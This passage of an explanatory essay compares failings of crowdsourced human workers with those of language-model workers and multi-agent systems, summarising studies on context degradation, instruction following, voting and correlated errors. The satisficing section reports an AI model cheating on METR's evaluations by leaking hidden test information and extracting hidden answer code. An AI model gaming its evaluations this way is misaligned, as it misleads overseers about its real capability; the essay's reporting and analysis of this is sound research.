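In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The smaller claims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The reviewer was actually glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap. The person writing rebuttals may have seen it, but could reply only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing. Missing evidence of this sort contributed to eight of the nine false claims that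 passed. Ought proposed letting people rebut a step in their own words, which would fix the workflow without changing the judges.

True claims failed for the opposite reason in about half of the 12 cases, because the evidence was too spread out or indirect to fit into a small argument. One review made a film sound good by describing its heroine's bad days at length, and no single sentence would have persuaded someone who hadn't read the rest. In eight of the 12 cases, the people who built the arguments also contributed to the failure by writing ambiguous claims or leaving out evidence, even though they were trained and motivated.

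Ought lists further weaknesses in the design. The employee who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, and was told to pick claims that suited a short argument. Many judges saw several steps of the same argument because there were few judges, although Ought dropped the judgments of anyone who said this had influenced them. These weaknesses make 69% a poor estimate of how the method would do on other claims. The individual mistakes are more informative, since a single example can show that a true quotation can mislead an honest judge.

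### The objection from ordinary organisations

Critics of factored cognition think the disappointing results were predictable. Companies divide thinking work among people every day, and their employees know how badly it goes. On this view, the main trouble is that explaining things takes a lot of effort and that the person who divides a task leaves out something that matters later. Selfishness matters less, since most staff in a slow bureaucracy are decent and trying to help. Ten engineers can design a better product than one, but they do it by talking constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. A problem with the laser may be easiest to fix in the software, and somebody has to know enough about both to see that. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would not learn enough about each other's work to do this.

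The critics accept that some jobs split well, as assembly lines show. But a hard research problem may contain a part that nobody can split without losing something essential, and that can ruin the whole solution. They also expect new problems in very large trees. If people pass the most convincing messages upwards, an alarming mistake can spread further than a dull truth, even when everybody is honest.

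Defenders reply that the people in the experiments were only standing in for AI systems, and that a tree of identical systems would differ from a company. Employees have their own careers and departments to look after, and economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to these conflicts of interest. Copies of one system would have fewer conflicts. They could also learn a complicated set of working rules once, while a company has to train every new employee. There could also be far more of them. If each copy can ask two subquestions and the tree is 100 levels deep, the bottom level alone has 2¹⁰⁰ copies.

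The critics find the point about training the most convincing of these and say somebody should test it on people. They doubt that adding more people would help, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. On conflicts of interest, they cite start-ups of about 20 people who share a goal and still struggle to coordinate. Relay supports this point, since its players all wanted to solve the puzzle and most of their effort was still misdirected.

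But those players had ten minutes each and no agreed method. Before anybody played, at least one defender guessed that a hard puzzle, one that took him about five hours, would take a relay more than 50 times as long, or over 1,500 players. He expected puzzles of about 45 minutes to go better, perhaps because one player would ignore the notes and see the answer. Critics repeat a second-hand account from a participant who said that roughly this happened. If so, the solved puzzles are little evidence about splitting work, although the players on "Prize Strings" do seem to have built on each other's progress.

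The disagreement is mostly about whether the difficulty of explaining comes from the people or from the problems. If it comes from people, who read slowly and don't know each other, then better training or a different kind of worker should reduce it. If a problem's parts depend on each other, any worker who sees only one part will be missing something. Ought's experiments include both kinds of difficulty. Workers lost ten minutes to reading notes, which is the first kind, and no short quotation could represent the review, which is the second. The experiments can't show how common each kind is, because Ought picked hard tasks, changed its methods as it went and never compared a practised group with a skilled person working alone. Success on these tasks would have been impressive, so failure rules out less than it would on an easy task.

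### Ought's move to language models

Ought came to a similar view of its own evidence. In Ought's August 2022 *AMA* ("ask me anything"), its staff recalled that choosing the right task for an experiment had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. They had tried essays, exam questions and film reviews, and when an experiment failed, they could not easily tell whether a simpler task would have worked or the method was wrong. The findings seemed "brittle" and unlikely to hold up in practical use. When someone raised the critics' argument, the staff called it an interesting perspective.

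By then Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that helps people find and review scientific papers, so that real users would supply the tasks. About 10,000 people a month were using it. Elicit was meant to answer a question by splitting it into steps that a person can check. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, it might check whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Many researchers ask this sort of question about many papers, so it is worth designing a good split once and reusing it, as with Cascade's taxonomies.

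Ought now used language models for the small tasks. It had begun this work in 2019 by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split questions into steps, such as how much all the world's beards weigh. The model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. In August 2022, Ought's staff said language models were barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, and Ought was cautious about what it could learn from them. That September, it announced a public session on its progress in using language models to break reasoning into subtasks that are easier to do and to evaluate.

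## Which individual failings models share with human workers

Language models have improved greatly since Ought's staff judged them in 2022. A requester could now give most of the tasks described so far to a model worker, a language model that does a task in place of a person.

Replacing human workers with models may not get rid of a failing, even if the models lack its cause in people, such as fatigue or piece-rate pay. Models can produce the same kind of bad work for other reasons, and a remedy designed for people may then do nothing.

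### Fatigue

A language model works from its context, which is all the input it receives, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Its weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while people use it. If a requester sends a thousand photographs, each in a separate call, the model that labels the last one is identical to the model that labelled the first. Tiredness and boredom build up from one task to the next, so a model doesn't develop them across separate calls, because nothing carries over between them.

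The symptom can still appear when many steps share one context. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) used 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, each cut into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per message. In more than 200,000 simulations with 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Little of the drop came from information lost in the cutting, since models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their original scores.

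Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early and then relied on the wrong answer. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The answer is five hours. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that answers one message too soon will give three hours and then have to abandon that answer. This failure resembles that of Little's blurred-text readers more than that of a tired worker. Performance dropped in conversations of only two messages, which are too short to tire anyone. It didn't drop in a translation task where each message added two more sentences, because later messages never changed what the earlier ones had asked for.

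Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop shrank to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran the same kind of test on question answering with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores fell by 17% when the models had no documents to consult, by 11.7% with a search system that used the whole conversation, and by 16.3% with one that used only the latest message. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though follow-up questions may also be harder.

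These tests spread information over several messages, so they don't show whether a long context is harmful in itself. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and asked for the code. One small model answered correctly at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated text around the statement. When the surrounding text consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Liu concludes that the competing material caused the drop. But nothing in the set-up seems to mark one code as the right one, so a careful person would have failed too. The result for unrelated text is more useful, although it comes from models that are tiny by current standards.

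Evidence on whether longer contexts make large models perform worse is mixed. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of the test puzzles with a context of about 99,000 tokens and 42.0% when extra puzzles stretched it to 790,000, a difference that could be chance. Both contexts were long, so the test would miss a decline at shorter lengths. In *ATLAS* (2026), a set of tests at different lengths, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score for finding information fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the maximum length rose from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, while its score for learning from examples in the context stayed at 98.3. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet did well in early messages and much worse in later ones. Cutting its context to 10,000 tokens helped, but it still did much worse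 than when it got the whole task in one message. Length therefore explains some of the decline in some tasks and very little in others.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, blames failures on the number of steps. In one test, nine models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven succeeded every time on two-step chains, but none succeeded more than a third of the time on 16-step chains. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This decline resembles a human worker's fatigue, but part of it probably comes from inherited mistakes. If a running balance is wrong at step five, the balances that depend on it are wrong too, even if the model does the later sums correctly. The models were also fairly old, and included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

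### Why a restart helps a model and not a person

A model forty messages into a conversation differs from the same model at the start only in the text that has accumulated, so deleting that text restores the original model exactly. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

Their data support the advice. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 out of 100 when details arrived one message at a time, 77 when a final message repeated all the details in the same conversation, and 91 when it received them as a list in a new conversation. The last two versions contained the same information, so the earlier messages and answers still in the context probably lowered the score by those 14 points.

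A requester can restart a model after every task, and the model needs no recovery time. A human worker's fatigue is physical, so a clear desk or a new list of tasks doesn't remove it. She needs rest, which takes time, and a requester on a crowdsourcing market can't make her take it.

Restarting also discards information the model needs. When Mittal kept the number of steps the same but gave models a shortened history, accuracy fell faster as jobs got longer. Mittal thinks this happened because the models lost the record of their earlier reasoning. A restart works best when a short note can hold everything the model needs, as in Laban's experiments, where the user's requirements fitted in a few lines.

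A new context also doesn't fix mistakes already in the work, just as a well-rested person who takes over a damaged document inherits its errors. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to edit a document and then reverse the edit, so that a perfect model would return the original. Each edit ran in a new session. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. That is only 1% to 2% per edit, which a requester who glanced at one result could easily miss.

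### Satisficing

Models aren't paid by the task and have nothing else to do with their time, so they lack the crowd worker's reason to satisfice, but training may supply a substitute. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward depends on a check, such as whether a program passes its tests, training strengthens anything that passes, including tricks that avoid the real task. This is similar to a market in which requesters approve all work that gets past an attention check.

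METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in its standard set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

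The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle row is so uncertain because leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

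METR did not determine why the models cheated, and it notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. Training that rewards models for passing is the most likely explanation, but these results don't test it.

The behaviour also differs from a Lazy Turker's in the effort involved. The Lazy Turker corrects one word and moves on, while a model that digs out hidden source code may do as much work as an honest attempt would take. Kittur and colleagues advised making a fake answer take as much effort as a real one. This deters people because the effort takes up their time, but it gives a model no reason to prefer the real answer. A requester would do better to keep the checks where the model can't reach them, and to look at how it got its answer as well as whether the answer passed.

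Models can also stop too early, which is closer to ordinary satisficing. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave four large open models difficult questions that required long web searches. In many runs, the model stopped long before its context was full, either reporting that it couldn't find the answer or giving a wrong answer after expressing doubt about it. With GLM-4.7, this happened in 58.2% of runs on one set of questions. It was also common among failed runs on questions that the same model usually got right, so more searching would probably have worked in many of those runs.

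Xia and colleagues told the models to continue searching, up to twice per run, but GLM-4.7's rate of early stops fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. This suggests that the cause is not something like low motivation. Changing the context worked much better. In one method, the main model gave parts of the search to separate copies, each of which returned only a summary. With Qwen3.5, this cut early stops from 53.4% to 6.4% and raised accuracy from 35% to 54%. The model also made more than twice as many searches and page visits, and 30% of runs now reached a limit without any answer. Much of the gain therefore came from working longer. Xia and colleagues think that a record of failed searches makes models more likely to stop, and that removing it keeps them searching.

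*Scaling Managed Agents* reports a similar failing in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which finished tasks too soon as it approached its context limit. Some people call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence of a feeling. Summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to prevent it, so Anthropic had to clear the context and start a new copy of the model with a handover note. Workers who quit when bored respond to a comic or a game, whereas removing text worked for the model.

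### Over-eagerness

Eager Beavers probably did too much in order to show that they had done the task, but models may write too much for a different reason. Developers train many models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often favour longer ones. Little's raters, for example, preferred the longer descriptions of photographs. A model trained on such ratings would tend to write more than the task needs.

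Models gave many overlong answers in Laban and colleagues' conversation experiment. Longer responses tended to contain more assumptions that the user had not stated, and the researchers think models later confused these with the user's requirements. Models also kept adding to wrong early answers, which bloated their final answers. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, wrote responses 33% longer than other models did and lost about as much accuracy as they did.

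This is some evidence that overlong answers reduce accuracy, but the researchers didn't test whether limiting length improves it. Difficult conversations might produce both long answers and wrong ones. The results also come from models released by early 2025, and newer ones may be more concise.

Soylent limited over-eager workers by letting them edit only the text around a patch, and a program can put the same limit on a model. The program has to enforce the limit, because a model with tools that allow small edits may not use them that way. In the document-editing experiment, Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code. The models relied mostly on the file-writing tool, and they corrupted 6% more of the content on average than they had without tools. The tools were basic, and better ones might have helped.

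### Misreading

Some of Soylent's workers skimmed their instructions and never saw the second requirement. A model's context includes the whole request, so it can't miss a requirement by skimming, and it rarely fails to meet two simple ones. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, given a single instruction, included required keywords 98% of the time and a title every time. Some single instructions were much harder, such as writing an exact number of characters, which it did only 62% of the time.

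Models do drop requirements when there are many of them. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews the recent tests:

- One asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 required words. The best model included only 68% of the 500, and most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 required words, models missed the later ones noticeably more often than the early ones.
- Another gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost no answer followed all of them, whatever the format of the list.
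- A third used prompts from real applications, with long and varied conditions. Even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of them.
- In a test with dialogues and checklists that experts had written, GPT-5 met every criterion in about 78% of cases.

Both models and people can fail to meet a long list of requirements partly because the chances of missing each one add up. *When Instructions Multiply* reports GPT-4o's success rates on 15 kinds of instruction, most of them above 85%. If the chances were independent, the model would satisfy all 15 at once only about 20% of the time. A person with the same rates would do no better, so a dropped requirement doesn't prove that the model overlooked it.

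Kutomanov tried to measure directly how many rules a model can follow at once. GPT-4o mini had to apply rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were equally hard and a program could check every word. The model handled 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Kutomanov has tested only this one small, older model.

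Models also follow requirements less accurately as a conversation gets longer. In a test of 50-message dialogues that Kutomanov describes, accuracy fell by more than 11% by the end with a single requirement and by more than 38% with several. Repeating the requirements at the end of the context often recovers much of the lost accuracy. In one test of older models, this raised the share of requirements met by 22 percentage points.

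Many of these scores depend on another model's judgement of whether an answer followed the instructions, and such judgements can be too lenient. Kutomanov reports that, with ten instructions at once, a model judge counted 66% of answers as fully correct, about three times the 21% counted by a program that checked them exactly.

Models handle vague instructions hardly better than people do. If a request asks for the price of an iPhone without naming a currency, neither a person nor a model can tell which price the requester wants, and the best response is to ask. Laban and colleagues found that models often made an assumption and answered instead, then stuck to the assumption after the user supplied the missing detail. Their simulated users always supplied the detail eventually, but real requesters may not. Manam and Quinn's human workers also sometimes failed to notice that they needed to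 ask.

### Missing knowledge

Soylent's proofreaders missed an error in "GUI" because they didn't know the abbreviation. A current model would almost certainly recognise it, since its training text covers far more subjects than any one worker has studied. Using models as workers therefore removes the most common kind of knowledge gap, where a task requires an ordinary education in a subject and the worker lacks one.

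Models still lack knowledge in specialised fields. The document-editing experiment covered 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, crystal structures and sheet music. Laban, Schnabel and Neville called a model "ready" for a field if it kept at least 98% of a document's content through 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready in Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 fields. Models did worse on earnings statements and music notation than on code.

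Less training text in these fields is one possible cause, but the experiment can't separate it from others. Programming languages have strict rules that make mistakes easier to avoid, and music notation is hard to follow as plain text even for someone who reads music. A test of the training-text explanation would have to give models the missing facts and see whether the errors disappeared.

Human workers sometimes reveal a lack of knowledge by leaving a question blank, saying it is too hard, or writing something obviously confused. The document errors were sparse but severe, with little to alert a non-specialist. A requester who gives work to a model because they don't know the field is poorly equipped to notice them.

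### Turnover and waiting

Models differ most from human workers in their availability. They don't leave for better-paid tasks, and a program can call them at any hour and run many copies at once. A job therefore doesn't have to stop when nobody accepts the next subtask, as one of Turkomatic's essays did.

Using models also largely removes the wait for workers. Soylent would have processed a typical paragraph in about two minutes instead of 20 if it had not had to wait for workers to accept the tasks. Delays can still occur when a model service is down or limits calls, but a requester can usually plan for these or pay to avoid them.

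A model worker remembers nothing from one call to the next, which protects it from fatigue but also prevents it from learning on the job. Hata and colleagues' checkers improved with practice, but a model won't unless the requester adds examples or notes to its instructions, or trains it further. At each restart, it loses anything it learned about a particular job except what it put in the handover note. Anthropic warns that the note must hold enough for the next copy to carry on, and Relay's players had the same difficulty with each other's notes.

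Developers also replace models. A requester may have spent weeks adjusting the instructions to suit one version, and the next version may not need the same adjustments. Anthropic cites the restarts it added for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the kind of workaround that can become outdated as models improve. When a human worker leaves, the requester loses one person's experience, but a change of model affects every worker in the system at once. The requester can test the new version before switching if the developer keeps the old one available long enough.

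### Causes and symptoms compared

The last column rates the evidence for the symptom in models. Where the evidence for its cause is weaker, the table says so.

| Human failing | Cause in people | Does the cause exist in models? | Nearest symptom in models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and boredom | Long hours and repetition | No, because nothing carries over between separate calls | Accuracy falls within one conversation or long context | Strong for conversations, including models from GPT-5 onward; mixed for length alone |
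| Satisficing | Piece-rate pay and low motivation | Not as pay, but training that rewards passing a check may have the same effect | Exploiting the check; ending a search too soon | Strong that both happen; weak on the cause |
| Over-eagerness | Wanting to show that the work is done | Unclear, although raters who like long answers may encourage it | Overlong answers with extra assumptions | Weak; mainly one study of models from 2025 or earlier |
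| Skimming instructions | Saving time | No, because the context includes every word | Dropping requirements when there are dozens of them, or late in a conversation | Strong for models up to 2025; thin for newer ones |
| Misreading vague instructions | Not knowing what the requester means | Yes | Guessing a missing detail and keeping to the guess | Moderate; simulated users only |
| Missing knowledge | Little education in the subject | Much less in common subjects; probably yes in specialised ones | Silent errors in specialised documents | Moderate for the errors; weak on the cause |
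| Turnover | Freedom to leave | No, although developers replace models | Information lost at each restart; instructions that suit only the old model | Weak; mostly one developer's account |
| Waiting for workers | Too few people willing to do the task | No | Service limits and outages | No direct measurements, but the difference follows from how models run |

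## Which failures of the workflow remain when models do the work

A model worker doesn't tire, but it still can't use information that nobody passed to it, and it will carry out a badly planned subtask as readily as a well-planned one. Ought's volunteers had both problems even though they wanted the experiments to succeed, so replacing people with models may not remove either. Researchers could test this by using models as the workers in workflows designed for crowds.

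### Crowd workflows copied with models

In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe a class assignment at Carnegie Mellon University in which 20 students each chose a published workflow and wrote prompts so that a model could do every subtask. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the most capable available when Wu designed the assignment. For comparison, each student also gave the model the whole job in a single prompt.

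Classmates then judged whether each copy was faithful to the original. Students had to use at least three test cases, and they judged whether their own copy beat the single prompt on most of them.

| Workflow | Copies | Faithful | Better than one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition, map and reduce (CrowdForge) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Writing satire (HumorTool) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Taking turns to improve an answer (Little) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
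| Sorting in small comparisons (Cheng) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Find-Fix-Verify (Soylent) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Price-divide-solve (Turkomatic) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelling the roles of words in a sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every workflow had at least one faithful copy and at least one that beat a single prompt, which Wu and colleagues count as partial success. But only 10 of the 19 copies in the table beat the single prompt, and the table leaves out one student without explanation. The students also chose the examples and measures and graded their own work. For Turkomatic, one student's essay prompts are far too little evidence to show whether a model plans better than a crowd.

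The students disagreed about what models need. All four who copied CrowdForge built the same design, while the three who copied Find-Fix-Verify built three different ones. One kept the vote in the Verify stage. Another replaced it with a step that repaired grammar, reasoning that models don't vary in effort and accuracy as people do. Wu and colleagues think this is wrong, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They suggest treating several answers to one prompt as votes from several workers.

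Models and people also responded differently to instructions. The model reacted strongly to vague comparisons such as a request for "more diverse" titles, whereas people tend to stay close to the first example they see. People were better at following instructions with competing demands because they balance them without thinking about it, while the model needed to be told which demand came first. A crowdsourcing page can also guide workers, for example by allowing edits only inside a highlighted patch, but the students' models received only text. Current models may handle competing demands much better than one from 2022.

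Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adapted three crowd workflows to chains of model calls: Cascade's for building taxonomies, Soylent's for shortening text and Mechanical Novel's for writing short stories. Crowd raters preferred the story chain's output to stories from a single prompt, but the chain needed more explicit steps than the crowd version to produce variety. Crowd workers give varied answers without being asked because they have lived different lives, and random variation between one model's answers does not replace that variety well.

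They also compared 68 papers on crowd workflows with 39 on chains, all published by August 2023. Nine of the chain papers used only a simple sequence of steps, compared with one of the crowd papers. Chains also less often included steps that evaluate or improve earlier work, so their designers were leaving out checks that crowd researchers had learned to include. The difference might reflect different tasks, because the chain papers more often dealt with problems such as mathematics, where a benchmark supplies the right answer.

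### Lost context and bad plans

Later systems let models send each other messages and play roles, such as programmer and tester. Researchers call these multi-agent systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how seven of them went wrong. Human experts first read about 150 records of complete runs and worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure. They then checked whether different people applied the list in the same way, using a statistic called kappa:

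κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list to a larger collection of 1,642 records.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (16%); not recognising when to stop (12%); ignoring the task's requirements (12%) |
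| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13%); drifting from the task (7%); not asking for clarification (7%) |
| Checking | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%); checking little or not at all (8%); stopping too early (6%) |

These are shares of the failures recorded, so they don't show how often a job fails.

Some of these kinds match what went wrong in Turkomatic, though its starvation failure has no counterpart among models. Drifting from the task is the same failure as looking up IKEA chairs instead of professors. Not recognising when to stop is close to endlessly splitting a road trip into subtasks, since nobody applies a rule for when the work is done, but the agents prolong a conversation while Turkomatic's workers enlarged a tree of subtasks.

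Lost context is harder to match, but the definition that fits best is "information withholding", in which an agent knows something another agent needs and doesn't pass it on. A Turkomatic planner who shortened a request did this. "Loss of conversation history" sounds similar, but it describes an agent that returns to an earlier point in its own conversation. Information withholding accounts for under 1% of the failures, which might suggest that models have nearly solved the problem.

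The list of failures does not carry over directly to task decomposition, because the agents in the sampled systems share more information than the workers in a decomposition tree do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that these agents had a common workspace and a common program directing them. When each agent has private information, as when a model sees only its own subtask, some failures on the list, such as repeating steps, no longer arise in the same form. Others become worse, including failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of a delegated task.

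The designers of the seven systems also wrote most of the plans, as fixed roles and handovers. The design failures are therefore better evidence about a split like CrowdForge's, where the requester sets the stages, than about plans that workers make during the job.

Checking failed because the agents checked the wrong things, a problem Soylent's designers would have recognised. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, and in one run its agents wrote a chess program. The agents in the Verify stage checked things such as whether the code compiled, but didn't test whether the game followed the rules of chess.

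Mistakes also spread from step to step, as they did among Little's blurred-text readers. In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the agent with the right view abandoned it. These are single cases, so they don't establish how often such failures happen.

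When Cemri and colleagues tried to repair ChatDev, clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25% to 34%, and a redesigned workflow raised it to 41%. The gain is encouraging, but chance could easily produce the difference between 25% and 41%, which fit 8 and 13 successes out of 32 tasks. Most of the programs still failed. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable.

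### One capable model against several at equal cost

If organisation is the problem, a requester might do better to give the whole job to one good model. Many early comparisons couldn't settle this, because a group of agents usually generates far more text than a single model. A fair test gives both the same text budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single model and groups of models the same number of thinking tokens, the text that a model generates while working towards an answer. On questions that require finding several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born, the single model matched or beat the groups.

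They explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let *C* be everything the first agent can read, *M* the message it writes from *C*, and *A* the correct answer. Then

I(*A*; *M*) ≤ I(*A*; *C*)

where I(*A*; *M*) is the amount of information that *M* contains about *A*. However good the message, the agent who receives only *M* can't know more about the answer than *C* already contained, and it usually knows less. Ought's judges lost information in just this way when they saw a quotation instead of the review.

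The inequality concerns what information is available, not how well a model uses it. A model that performs badly with a long, cluttered context may do better with a short message that contains less information. Tran and Kiela accept that groups can become competitive in that situation. This effect probably explains why Xia and colleagues got more accurate searches when separate copies of a model returned only summaries.

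Other comparisons in 2026 mostly agree with them. *PACE* (2026) reviews several:

- Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations with tools. The benefit of extra agents shrank as the single model got better, and became a loss once that model could solve about 45% of the tasks alone.
- Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate between agents often tied with or trailed a simple majority vote on the same budget.
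- Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents who had to reach a consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as a model correcting itself, and were no more accurate. They also found that larger groups coordinated worse, which they compare to the Ringelmann effect, the tendency of people to contribute less each as their group grows.

The 45% threshold matters most for a requester because a single model may now handle a task that needed a group of models last year. Decomposition won't necessarily disappear, because requesters also give better models harder jobs, and a single model may again fall below the threshold on those.

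Some results favour groups. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) used Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, to predict diagnoses from clinical notes. Taking the most common of many answers to one prompt scored barely better than a single answer, but used about 19,000 tokens per note instead of 1,900. Panels with different instructions improved the score more. The best panel sent each note to three specialists and called an arbitrator only when they disagreed. It scored 87.5 out of 100, against 85.8 for a plain majority vote, but used more than twice as many tokens (15,500 against 6,300).

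Few comparisons include the newest models. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol planned eight power systems for a base year, once as a single agent and once as a group. The two plans had identical costs in five cases, and the group's plan was slightly more expensive in the other three (New York, Mexico and South Africa). These costs are for the power systems and exclude the model calls. Because the group never produced a better plan, its results did not justify any extra calls.

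### Five copies of one model

A majority vote works well only if the voters make different mistakes, so Ferreira's finding that a vote often did as well as a debate may not justify requesters dropping the discussion.

Five calls to one model use the same weights, so they may well make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a vote over five calls will be right 83.7% of the time, as it would with five independent people of the same accuracy. If it instead always answers 70% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, voting will still score 70%, however many calls are made. Voting selects the model's most common answer, so it removes only errors that differ from that answer.

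In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that models that don't know an answer often don't spread their guesses evenly across the options. Their wrong answers follow patterns that different models partly share. Wu and colleagues' suggestion to count repeated answers as votes is therefore only partly right.

Using five different models should help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by a different Kim and colleagues, covers 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On one of the leaderboards, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce a match 33% of the time.

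Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is based on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection. A requester who put the Google and Writer models on the same panel would pay for a second model that adds almost no independent judgment.

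More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for whether they had the same developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with CAPA, a measure that has the same form as kappa. In CAPA, the agreement expected by chance depends on how accurate the two models are, since two very accurate models will often agree because both are right.

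An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also uses which answer each model gave and the probabilities it assigned to the options. If two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, with both right on 75% and both wrong on 15%, their error consistency is 0.69 whichever wrong answers they choose. Leaving the probabilities aside, their CAPA is 0.71 if they always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and 0.28 if they never do. Only in the first case would the two models win a vote for the wrong option.

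In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The vote scored lower partly because the models shared errors and partly because it counted weak models equally with strong ones.

At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, but if the questions have four options, 15 random guesses would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The paper also claims that no way of combining the answers could recover the right one without supervision. It shows this only for the majority vote, although methods that estimate reliability from agreement, like Dawid and Skene's, would have trouble with models that tend to be wrong on the same questions.

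### A million steps with no errors

Voting can still work very well with copies of one model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system, MAKER, correctly made all 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

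It works like this:

1. The program gives a model the overall strategy and the current position of the disks, and asks for a single move.
2. It discards any answer that is too long or has the wrong format, because such answers suggest that the model has become confused.
3. It repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
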